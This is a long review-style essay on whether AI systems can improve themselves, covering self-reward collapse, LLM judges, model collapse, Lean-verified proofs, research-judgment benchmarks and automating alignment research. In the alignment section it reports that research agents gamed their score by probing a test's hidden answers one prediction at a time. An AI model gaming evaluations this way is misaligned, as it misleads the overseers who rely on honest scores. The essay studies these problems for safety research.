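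Pu and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that training on a fixed set of problems should still help as long as the evaluator accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The gate with a 40% leak easily met that condition, since it admitted every valid program and only 40% of the invalid ones. In self-play, though, bad problems affect which problems the proposer writes next, so errors build up in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

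Even with the strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool, because the proposer had largely run out of new problems of suitable difficulty.

### When a model grades its own answers

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a common way to train a model without an answer key, which is to reward agreement among its answers. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. This should help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt.

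In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of repeated updates on this reward. If the model gives its most common answer with probability *p*, a full update raises that probability to *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*), whether the answer is right or wrong. Here *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far training allows the model to move. With *k* = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and reaches about 96% after five updates. Real updates move only part of the way, but He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

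The researchers also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer the model was already most likely to give. On a large training set, rewarding agreement with the majority vote at first worked as well as training with the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five self-reward methods, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

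The wrong labels appear to cause the collapse. In a similar experiment, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that hiding only the wrong labels kept training stable.

Majority voting can work even when many of its labels are wrong, because the evaluator can still grade most attempts correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty evaluators, cites a case in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were. If the most common answer is wrong, the evaluator misgrades only the attempts that gave that answer and the attempts that gave the right one. Suppose the model is unsure, and 10% of its attempts give the most common answer, which is wrong, while 5% give the right one. The other 85% are also wrong, and they correctly earn nothing. But if training makes the model so sure that 90% of its attempts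 give the same wrong answer, at least 90% of the grades are wrong. The model's growing confidence makes the evaluator worse, which Tan and colleagues call a self-confirming loop.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found another reason for the early success. Each training update combines the adjustments suggested by a whole batch of problems. A problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label had little effect on the problem it belonged to. The overall effect of wrong labels depended on whether they pushed the model in the same direction. Unrelated errors largely cancel, so their total grows roughly in proportion to √*B* in a batch of *B* problems, while a signal that the problems share eventually grows in proportion to *B*.

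In the five models the researchers tested, updates from majority voting pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly flipping 30% of the true grades also preserved the direction but shrank the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its full size. When the researchers instead flipped the same share by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed the right way. Training on true answers still outperformed majority voting in the long run, even though the two methods' updates matched closely at each stage.

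An evaluator's two error rates are therefore not enough to grade it. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time but always favours long answers may do more harm than one that is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to each other.

### Judges and self-critique

The hierarchy ranks learned judges above a model's own confidence, but Tan and colleagues found the reverse on mathematics problems. They trained copies of one model with different rewards and averaged each copy's scores on six benchmarks. Training on true answers raised the average from 25.7% to 38.9%. Rewarding confidence raised it to 33.7% and majority voting raised it to 33.0%, but using a language model as the judge lowered it to 13.4%.

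This doesn't refute the hierarchy, because Tan and colleagues count their judge among methods in which a model rewards itself, and an independent judge might do better. But it suggests that the type of evaluator is a poor guide unless we also know who is judging what. When two models pooled their answers and the method gave less weight to confident mistakes, the score rose to 37.5%, close to the score from training on true answers.

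How well self-checking works also depends on the task. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The models kept improving without the usual collapse, and the score of one that had already learned to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. A less polished model improved with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another.

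Judging research is much harder than checking a sum. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, which pairs 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions with human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models judged the proposals too favourably. In the ResearchArena study, automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best AI agent's papers as highly as the average human submission. Reviews that also examined the code and data, and reviews by people, showed that this rating was too generous.

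A model can also try to improve an answer by criticising it repeatedly. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) gave three small models from 2024 tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. Each model revised its answer ten times. Half of the 144 sequences had no outside help, and the other half included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third revision. Without help, the change from one version to the next fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. With the check, the change rebounded by 28%.

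Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a single outside check restores progress, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The 55% and 28% refer to edit distance, which measures how much the text changed, not whether it improved. A correct answer should stop changing, and a model will naturally rewrite more after receiving new information, so the rebound doesn't show whether the outside check raised accuracy. The more useful result is that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly in the sequences without help, so the rewriting there didn't make the answers more accurate.

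### Whether checking deserves the credit

Results in mathematics, programming and games are easy to check, but these fields also have huge amounts of training data, cheap experiments and many researchers. Any of these advantages could explain why self-improvement has gone furthest there. Chen and colleagues raise several of these possibilities when they ask why some kinds of self-improvement research are much more common than others. Prompting an existing model costs little, while training one requires expensive chips, and researchers quickly move into an area once somebody publishes a method that works.

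Comparing chess with short stories can't settle this, because the two differ in all of these ways. Experiments that change only the evaluator are much better evidence, because more data or more researchers can't explain their results. Pu and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of task, and accuracy fell from about 70% to almost zero when they removed the gate. Tan and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, and the average score ranged from 13.4% to 38.9% depending on the reward.

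AlphaZero also counts against the view that data was the main cause of success, since it used no human games. It does fit the view that cheap experiments were the cause, because a computer can play millions of games of chess against itself for very little money. But the effect of cheap experiments is hard to separate from that of a checkable goal, since a goal is checkable only if we can afford to check it.

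What a model has already learned also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models with rewards based on confidence and on majority voting. All eventually failed except one specialised in mathematics, which stayed stable only with majority voting. He et al. found that prior learning largely determined how long a model lasted before collapsing. A Llama-family base model failed within 40 steps, while a Qwen-family one lasted about 200. If a model already knows a subject well, its preferred answers are more often right, so a weak evaluator remains good enough for longer.

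The evaluator therefore has its own effect, which can be very large. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between, for example, programming and choosing research questions would remain if both had the same data, money and attention. Most of the controlled experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems.

### Whether training on self-generated data must degrade a model

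A loop can also fail because of its training data. When each version of a model trains on text written by the previous one, the output becomes less varied and rare patterns disappear. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024.

Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose 1% of sentences use a certain construction, and a model writes 100 sentences to train its successor. There is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance that none of them uses it, in which case a successor trained only on them can't learn it. A larger sample is more likely to include the construction but can still miss much rarer ones.

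Pessimists think model collapse limits self-improvement in principle. Chen and colleagues cite Hector Zenil's argument that a model's output must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. Optimists regard collapse as an engineering problem. *No Model Required* (2026) lists some of their remedies, including adding real human text in every generation, using a separate model to filter the data, and keeping the documents the model predicts least well. But a filter that keeps only sentences that sound grammatical can make collapse worse.

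The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Zenil's argument concerns loops that stop receiving outside information, while most of the remedies supply it. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models on their own output for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. Without a filter, the models' language at first became more compositional, meaning that the parts of an expression determined its meaning more regularly, but this gain later reversed. Selecting text by how well it served a task sustained the gain, while selecting text at random did not. A test after the first few generations would not have revealed the reversal, just as an early test would not have revealed the collapse under majority voting.

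*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, and finds that filtering both a model's training data and its output can help. The paper makes the deliberately harsh assumption that an adversary feeds the generator's past output back word for word, whereas real training data mixes human and machine text and often paraphrases both.

He and colleagues found one case in which a model could train on its own votes without collapsing. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Even when they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, its scores on other problems rose. They suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. If so, this method can safely produce a modest gain, but not unlimited improvement.

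Nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough, and Chen and colleagues put this question first on their list of open problems. The published results are mixed. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. In another, the outside evaluator had a precision of only 25–39%, so most of what it approved was wrong. Using it to adjust the weight of each vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using it to discard answers made the results worse.

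But in Pu and colleagues' self-play experiment, a leak of only 5% was enough to make the solver's agreement diverge from its accuracy. The minimum probably depends on whether the evaluator's errors cancel out and whether they affect what the system trains on next.

The outside information also has to cover the mistakes that the loop can't detect. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the signals available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that an evaluator accepts. They add audits by a more reliable source, which checks some of the answers, and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, auditing only part of the output reduced the accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. An auditor can look up the answer to an arithmetic problem or run a program, but there is no answer key, even for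 a small sample, for which mathematical problems are worth years of work.

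## Turning a vague goal into one that can be checked

In 2013, Kruel gave being better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive, as an example of a vague goal. Kruel also predicted that AI's progress at a skill would depend partly on how hard it is to formalise the skill and define success. The prediction has held up better than the example, because people have since made one large part of mathematics about as easy to score as chess, and AI has become extraordinarily good at that part. A goal can therefore become less vague when somebody devises a way to check it, although some vagueness usually remains.

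### Proving a statement

The proof checker behind the main results of 2026 is Lean. A person or an AI writes a statement in Lean's formal language (for example, that *n* + 0 = *n* for every whole number *n*) and then writes the proof as code. Every step has to follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result, and many earlier results come from a shared library called Mathlib. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step in the same way, regardless of who or what wrote the proof and how many failed attempts came before it.

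Proving a statement in Lean is about as checkable as a goal can be. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof. It rejects some correct proofs because they skip steps that any expert could fill in, but a system can add those steps and resubmit. A yes-or-no result doesn't show which of two failed attempts came closer, so provers break a long proof into smaller statements and check each one to measure partial progress.

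For the Navier–Stokes problem, people supplied the definition of winning that Kruel thought mathematics lacked. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution and set out four official statements, A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says researchers gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, proved C and D about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians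 confidence in the result.

Lean could not check whether the decisions people made along the way were wise. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the institute's prize problems. At first its agents worked on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. Then nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the new solution. Later they passed the most useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

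Ten weeks later, the same kind of check settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody can review a proof that long by eye. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people recompiled the proof without finding an error, two checkers separate from Lean's own kernel accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

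In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. By this account, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right version of that setting for the real problem. Claude then took the work much further than he had.

If "better than Tao" means proving statements that no one, including Tao, had been able to prove, then a check for it exists, and AI working with people now passes it. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi also quotes, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI suggests, more cautiously, that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, since wedding plans have no equivalent of a proof checker.

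### What the checker leaves to people

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains, somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by a million, because no such number exists to serve as a counterexample. A mistake in a long definition can make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially true in the same way.

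The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib, and unwire.hk reports that the two statements matched exactly. Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't weaken the result, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

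A correct formal statement can also be weaker than the result people hoped for. Statement C allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved a stronger result without an outside force. A system scored only on statement C would not have scored higher for going on to prove the stronger result.

Lean certifies trivial theorems as readily as important ones, so a system told to prove as many theorems as possible could prove that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 2, and so on. A system could also invent endless definitions that nobody needs. This didn't happen with the 2026 results because mathematicians had spent decades, and in one case 167 years, deciding that those problems mattered.

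For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced them also explained something. "Prove it" and "explain it" were two ways to make the same goal more precise, and few people needed to choose between them because meeting one nearly always meant meeting the other. Lean can check a proof that no one understands. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Another mathematician thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

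In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) announced the November results in order of how "digested" they were, starting with a human-readable proof about fluids without viscosity and ending with the Riemann hypothesis. Ordering them by fame would reverse the list. Besides a valid proof, the Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so on 22 November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

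A narrower version of Kruel's objection therefore still holds, because people had to turn each important question into a formal statement before the fast progress could begin.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

Most goals have no equivalent of Lean, so developers build evaluators from human judgment, which puts them low in the verification hierarchy. The simplest is a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. A rubric for mathematical questions might score importance and tractability (how likely anyone is to make progress). If question A gets 9 for importance and 3 for tractability, and question B gets 5 and 6, then A wins 12 to 11 with equal weights. If tractability counts double, B wins 17 to 15. People with different tastes may still disagree about the weights, but the rubric lets them see where they disagree.

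AI can do some of the work of making a goal checkable. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote their own rubrics and narrowed the gap with expert-written ones. Other studies they cite replaced a single overall mark with yes-or-no questions that a person can audit. But if a rubric omits a quality that matters, that quality can change without affecting the mark, as caution could in the earlier example of a goal that left it out. A person or a model also has to mark each item.

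Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The model gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which output a person would prefer. In the usual version, if two outputs score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so a lead of one point means about 73%. Nobody has to say what makes an output good, which makes the method attractive for goals like helpfulness or good prose.

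The formula assumes, though, that a single number for each output can represent what people prefer. Suppose people's preferences form a circle, with two-thirds choosing A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. The formula fits these preferences best when it gives all three outputs the same score. The tie hides the disagreement, and accidents in the training data may decide which output scores slightly higher. A reward model can thus make a vague goal precise without anyone having decided what the goal means.

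Developers can also reward the steps of an answer instead of only its result. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to work by Lightman and others, who found that scoring the intermediate steps of a solution worked better than scoring the final answer. Scoring only the answer rewards lucky guesses. Steps are often easier to judge than a whole piece of work, but people had to label a great many steps to train the scorer. Correct steps can also still produce a pointless result.

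Developers increasingly ask a language model to judge answers. Early studies found that these judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but were biased by the order and length of the answers and favored their own. Such errors are shared and push in one direction, which makes them the most damaging kind in training. One response is to have another model evaluate the judge's decisions and to train the judge on those evaluations.

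Whether a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a judge approves 20% of flawed proposals, and a second model reviews its approvals. If the second model catches half of those flawed proposals, 10% still get through. If it has the same blind spots as the first, all 20% get through, now with two approvals. A third judge could share those blind spots too, so the chain has to end in something people trust for another reason. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the substitutes for checkable work is yet nearly as reliable as running code.

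The most ambitious method trains the evaluator alongside the system it scores, so that the standard rises as the work improves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine achieved a gain this way, but it tested each new evaluator against known answers. The method assumes a supply of such answers, or at least some other check that stays fixed while the system and evaluator change. Chen and colleagues describe research agents that revise their own rubrics as they work, and consider it an open question whether such schemes stabilize or accumulate bias.

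Researchers can sometimes create the answers needed to check a model's work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing its forecasts against what happened next. An evaluator of mathematical taste could similarly be tested on whether it can pick out the open questions of 1980 that later proved fruitful. However, waiting for outcomes is slow, and researchers still need a way to measure them. Some benchmarks score research ideas by their later citations, which reflect fashion as well as merit. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether help from AI lets them do better. Researchers can check the results because they know where they planted the mistakes, but real mistakes may not look like planted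 ones.

### Judging a research proposal

Research judgment matters more than most unscored skills, because an AI that improves itself has to decide which experiments are worth running. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a modest part of that judgment, the ability to recognise before an experiment runs that its design couldn't answer the question. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept the 1,099 on which reviewers had largely agreed, 641 rated highly for soundness and 458 rated poorly. A model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results, and twelve models then judged which proposals were sound.

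On average, the models passed 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. If a laboratory had used the average model as a filter, about 63% of the proposals it approved would have been sound, compared with 58% if it had approved them all.

The researchers then told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The approval rate fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but it also fell to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict wording, so better prompting can help some models, but no single wording worked for all of them.

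The two sets of error rates would affect an automated research loop quite differently. Suppose a system generates 1,000 proposals and only 100 are sound.

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92 | 666 | 12% |
| Strict | 36 | 179 | 17% |

With the ordinary instructions, the system would spend most of its computing time on experiments that can't support their conclusions. With the strict instructions, it would save a lot of that time but reject nearly two-thirds of the good ideas. Neither version makes the approved list much better than the original.

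The comparison may be unfair to the models, because the conference reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, and some of their ratings may reflect evidence the models didn't have. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' extra information explains only part of the problem. The benchmark also has limits. It leaves out middling proposals, which are probably the hardest to judge, and it predates the models behind the autumn's results in mathematics. Newer models may do better.

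### Thinking of a direction

A perfect score on this benchmark would still leave the larger part of research judgment untested, because a sound experiment can address a question that nobody needs answered. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed direction from thinking of one. They regard judging as a checking problem that better evaluators could solve. Thinking of a direction includes deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth the effort. Ranking evaluators can't help with that, because they all start from a given question.

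Some recent experiments suggest that AI can find its own directions once people have fixed the question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work in parallel on an open problem with a numerical score. The team improved faster and reached a higher final score when each agent began with a different, loosely worded direction than when the agents chose for themselves and soon crowded into a few popular approaches. But the team did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents committed to them wasted computing time that they would otherwise have redirected in response to early results.

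At this level, a vague instruction worked better than a precise one. It left the agents free to drop a bad idea, and the final score was still exact. The argument that vagueness limits improvement applies much more to how a system scores its results than to the hints it gets about where to look.

A later study casts doubt on whether agents need even the hints. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own directions in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had first read a survey of earlier work, though, so none started without human ideas. Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste. If taste only means picking directions that turn out to work, they suggest, trying many different ones might do as well.

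That is plausible when a test takes an hour and returns a number, but less so for a mathematician deciding how to spend ten years. In both studies people had already chosen the problem, so we can't tell from either whether the agents would have recognised a better one. Chen and colleagues also mention an experiment in which agents could read records of earlier failed attempts. The records sped up their work but sometimes kept capable agents from trying a different approach.

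### Whether alignment research is harder to check

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and capability research is work on making them better at tasks. If success is easier to check in capability research than in alignment research, a self-improving system could become much more capable before anyone could tell whether it was safe.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly watch a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, argue over the results and make new predictions. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the far future, they can only think about the work and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Capability research has many numbers to watch and some normal science. Alignment research has some of both,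 but it also includes conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to plan for and whether the evidence shows that a system is safe.

Carlsmith expects that conceptual part to be the hardest to automate. He is fairly optimistic about experiments on alignment, because researchers can inspect and rerun AI models far more freely than biologists can with cells or brains. He proposes automating those experiments and using them to find better ways of evaluating the rest of the research. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they want AI to produce good product designs and business strategies, which are also vague goals. But evaluation in other fields may improve too late to help.

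A commenter on the LessWrong post of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more pessimistic. The commenter argues that capability research can fall back on measuring revenue, or eventually the world's output of chips and electricity, while alignment research has only fallible human judgment. Researchers can also recover more easily from a failed attempt to make AI more capable than from a failed attempt to align it, because they can try again. The commenter suspects that no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove this advantage.

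*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Human judgment on such questions is unreliable, and training AI on human approval will favour the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. AIs doing research may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, which would weaken a check built on mistakes that people had planted.

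They are especially worried about combining evidence. Suppose a laboratory runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 0.001%. But if half of each test's failures come from one mistaken assumption that all five share, the chance is about 5%, 5,000 times as high. The laboratory could report every result honestly and correctly, and its overall conclusion would still be far too confident if it treated the tests as independent. AI researchers built on the same model are likely to share more assumptions than a group of people would.

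The best opposing evidence comes from experiments with numerical targets. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model has to train a more capable one. It stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that a method closes. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, summed this up as automated research beating humans.

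The agents succeeded, as measured by the score, but they also looked for ways to raise it without solving the problem. Some worked out the test's hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of the tricks they later found. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding tasks. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect a better adaptation might have worked. They also conclude the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which is the part that people did here.

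Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed a tougher evaluation. Their agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, each measured by three to five public benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. With three benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of the distance on two and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 50% of the distance on each of the three has a geometric mean of 50%. This is in effect the strict acceptance rule, applied to benchmarks instead of sharpenings.

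The strict rule didn't stall the search, presumably because benchmarks for the same failure tend to agree. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on larger models. Agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't get this general improvement. Several imperfect measures together therefore captured more of what people meant by "less deceptive" than any single measure did.

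On the seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

These experiments count against the claim that alignment research as a whole is hard to automate. The part with good benchmarks looks about as easy to automate as much of capability research. They don't resolve the concerns of Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about failures that nobody can yet measure and about the judgment that the benchmarks together are enough. Capability research also involves vague judgments, such as which training method to bet on, but researchers usually discover a bad bet when the new model performs poorly. If a laboratory wrongly judges that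 its next model is safe, it may learn of the mistake only after the model is in use.

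## Deciding what must be fixed in advance

Before the agents in those alignment experiments started work, people had chosen the problem, written the scoring code and set a budget. Kruel considered this kind of preparation a serious obstacle to fast self-improvement, because he thought many of the concepts involved could not yet be described mathematically.

"Fixed in advance" can mean that somebody has to supply a part before the loop can start, or that the loop must be unable to change that part later. A search strategy, for example, has to exist at the start, but a system can replace it after the first round. Even a Gödel machine, which can rewrite nearly all of its own software, starts from axioms that programmers wrote.

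### What a loop needs in order to start

In one of Kruel's threads, a commenter pointed out that an instruction to "maximise *f*(*x*)" isn't enough to make a working program, even with a perfect definition of *f*. The programmer also has to supply a method, such as trying 1,000 random values of *x* and remembering the best. A slightly cleverer program might remember the ten best values and try more numbers close to them. Programs can learn better strategies as they run, but somebody has to write the first learning strategy.

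With the same goal and evaluator, one search method can be much faster than another. Suppose *x* is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and *f* rises to a single peak and then falls. Trying 1,000 different values at random gives a 0.1% chance of hitting the peak. But a program that compares two neighbouring values in the middle of the range can tell which side the peak is on and discard the other half. Repeating this on the remaining values finds the peak within twenty comparisons. This method depends on knowing that *f* has only one peak, because with several it can settle on the wrong one.

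Learned systems, however, get much of their method from data. Nobody writes rules for how a language model should spot a slow loop in a program. The model learns that in training, along with thousands of other tricks for improving code. This weakens the commenter's point but doesn't refute it, because developers still write the training algorithm and the code that prompts the model for a proposal, tests it and saves the result. But that code can be short, and much of it can be reused for other goals.

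The pi program has six parts that somebody might have to fix in advance, and we can test whether each is necessary by imagining the program without it. Without an evaluator, the program can't tell whether a new routine is faster than the old one, and it will probably get worse, since most changes to working code do harm. Without a search strategy, it never generates any changes to try. Without permission to change its own code, it might find a better routine but could never install it. Without an acceptance rule, it scores new versions but never replaces the current one. The program needs all four of these parts to improve, though a crude version of each is enough.

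An AI's goal doesn't have to include a preference for speed. The pi program counts a faster routine as a gain only because its score is in digits per second. If it were scored only on producing correct digits, all correct programs would tie. But an AI could learn to write better proofs even if its goal ignored how long they take. A preference for fast results can even slow improvement down. Suppose one search strategy finds a 1% gain every day, while another finds a 50% gain every 30 days. After 30 days the daily gains have compounded to about 35%, so a system that always took the next available gain would end up behind.

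Limits on resources such as computing time mostly just restrict how many candidates a program can test. The exception is a time limit on each test. Without one, a candidate might run forever and the evaluator might never return a score.

| Part | Needed for any improvement? | Effect on speed | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Yes | Detailed feedback shortens the search | Abilities it can't score improve only as a side effect |
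| Search strategy | Yes, but a crude one will do | Often very large | A poor one can get stuck early |
| Permitted changes | Yes, at least one | A wider set takes longer to search | Sets the outer limit |
| Acceptance rule | Yes | Decides how often the system changes | Too strict a rule stalls, and too loose a rule lets the system drift |
| Preference for speed | No | Usually helps | Little |
| Resource limits | No, except a time limit on tests | Usually slow it | Bound how far it gets |

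### Faster search and wider permissions

A system's score can rise because it has become better at finding solutions or because it can now solve new problems, so the two are easy to confuse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates them by defining two sets of tasks. A system's *native reach* contains the tasks that have an acceptable solution under its default settings, and its *closure frontier* contains the tasks that have one under at least one choice of settings its rules permit. Both sets depend only on whether a solution exists that the checker would accept, not on how hard it is to find.

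Lu tested the distinction on small programs that take eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and use seven gates to combine them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one output remains. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ), and all seven start as AND. A repair agent has to change gates until the program matches a target on all 256 possible inputs, but permissions limit which gates it may change. If it may change all seven, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs, and each computes a different function. If it may change only the four first-round gates, there are 81. Lu also ran a smaller version with four inputs and three gates.

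The agent used one of two search strategies, both of which went through the candidates in the same order. One submitted every candidate to the checker until the checker accepted one. The other used the checker's feedback. Whenever the checker rejected a candidate, it returned an input the candidate got wrong, along with the right answer. The agent then skipped any later candidate that got one of those inputs wrong.

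| Inputs | Gates open to change | Solvable targets | Average checker calls, no feedback | Average checker calls, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 4 | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | 7 | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

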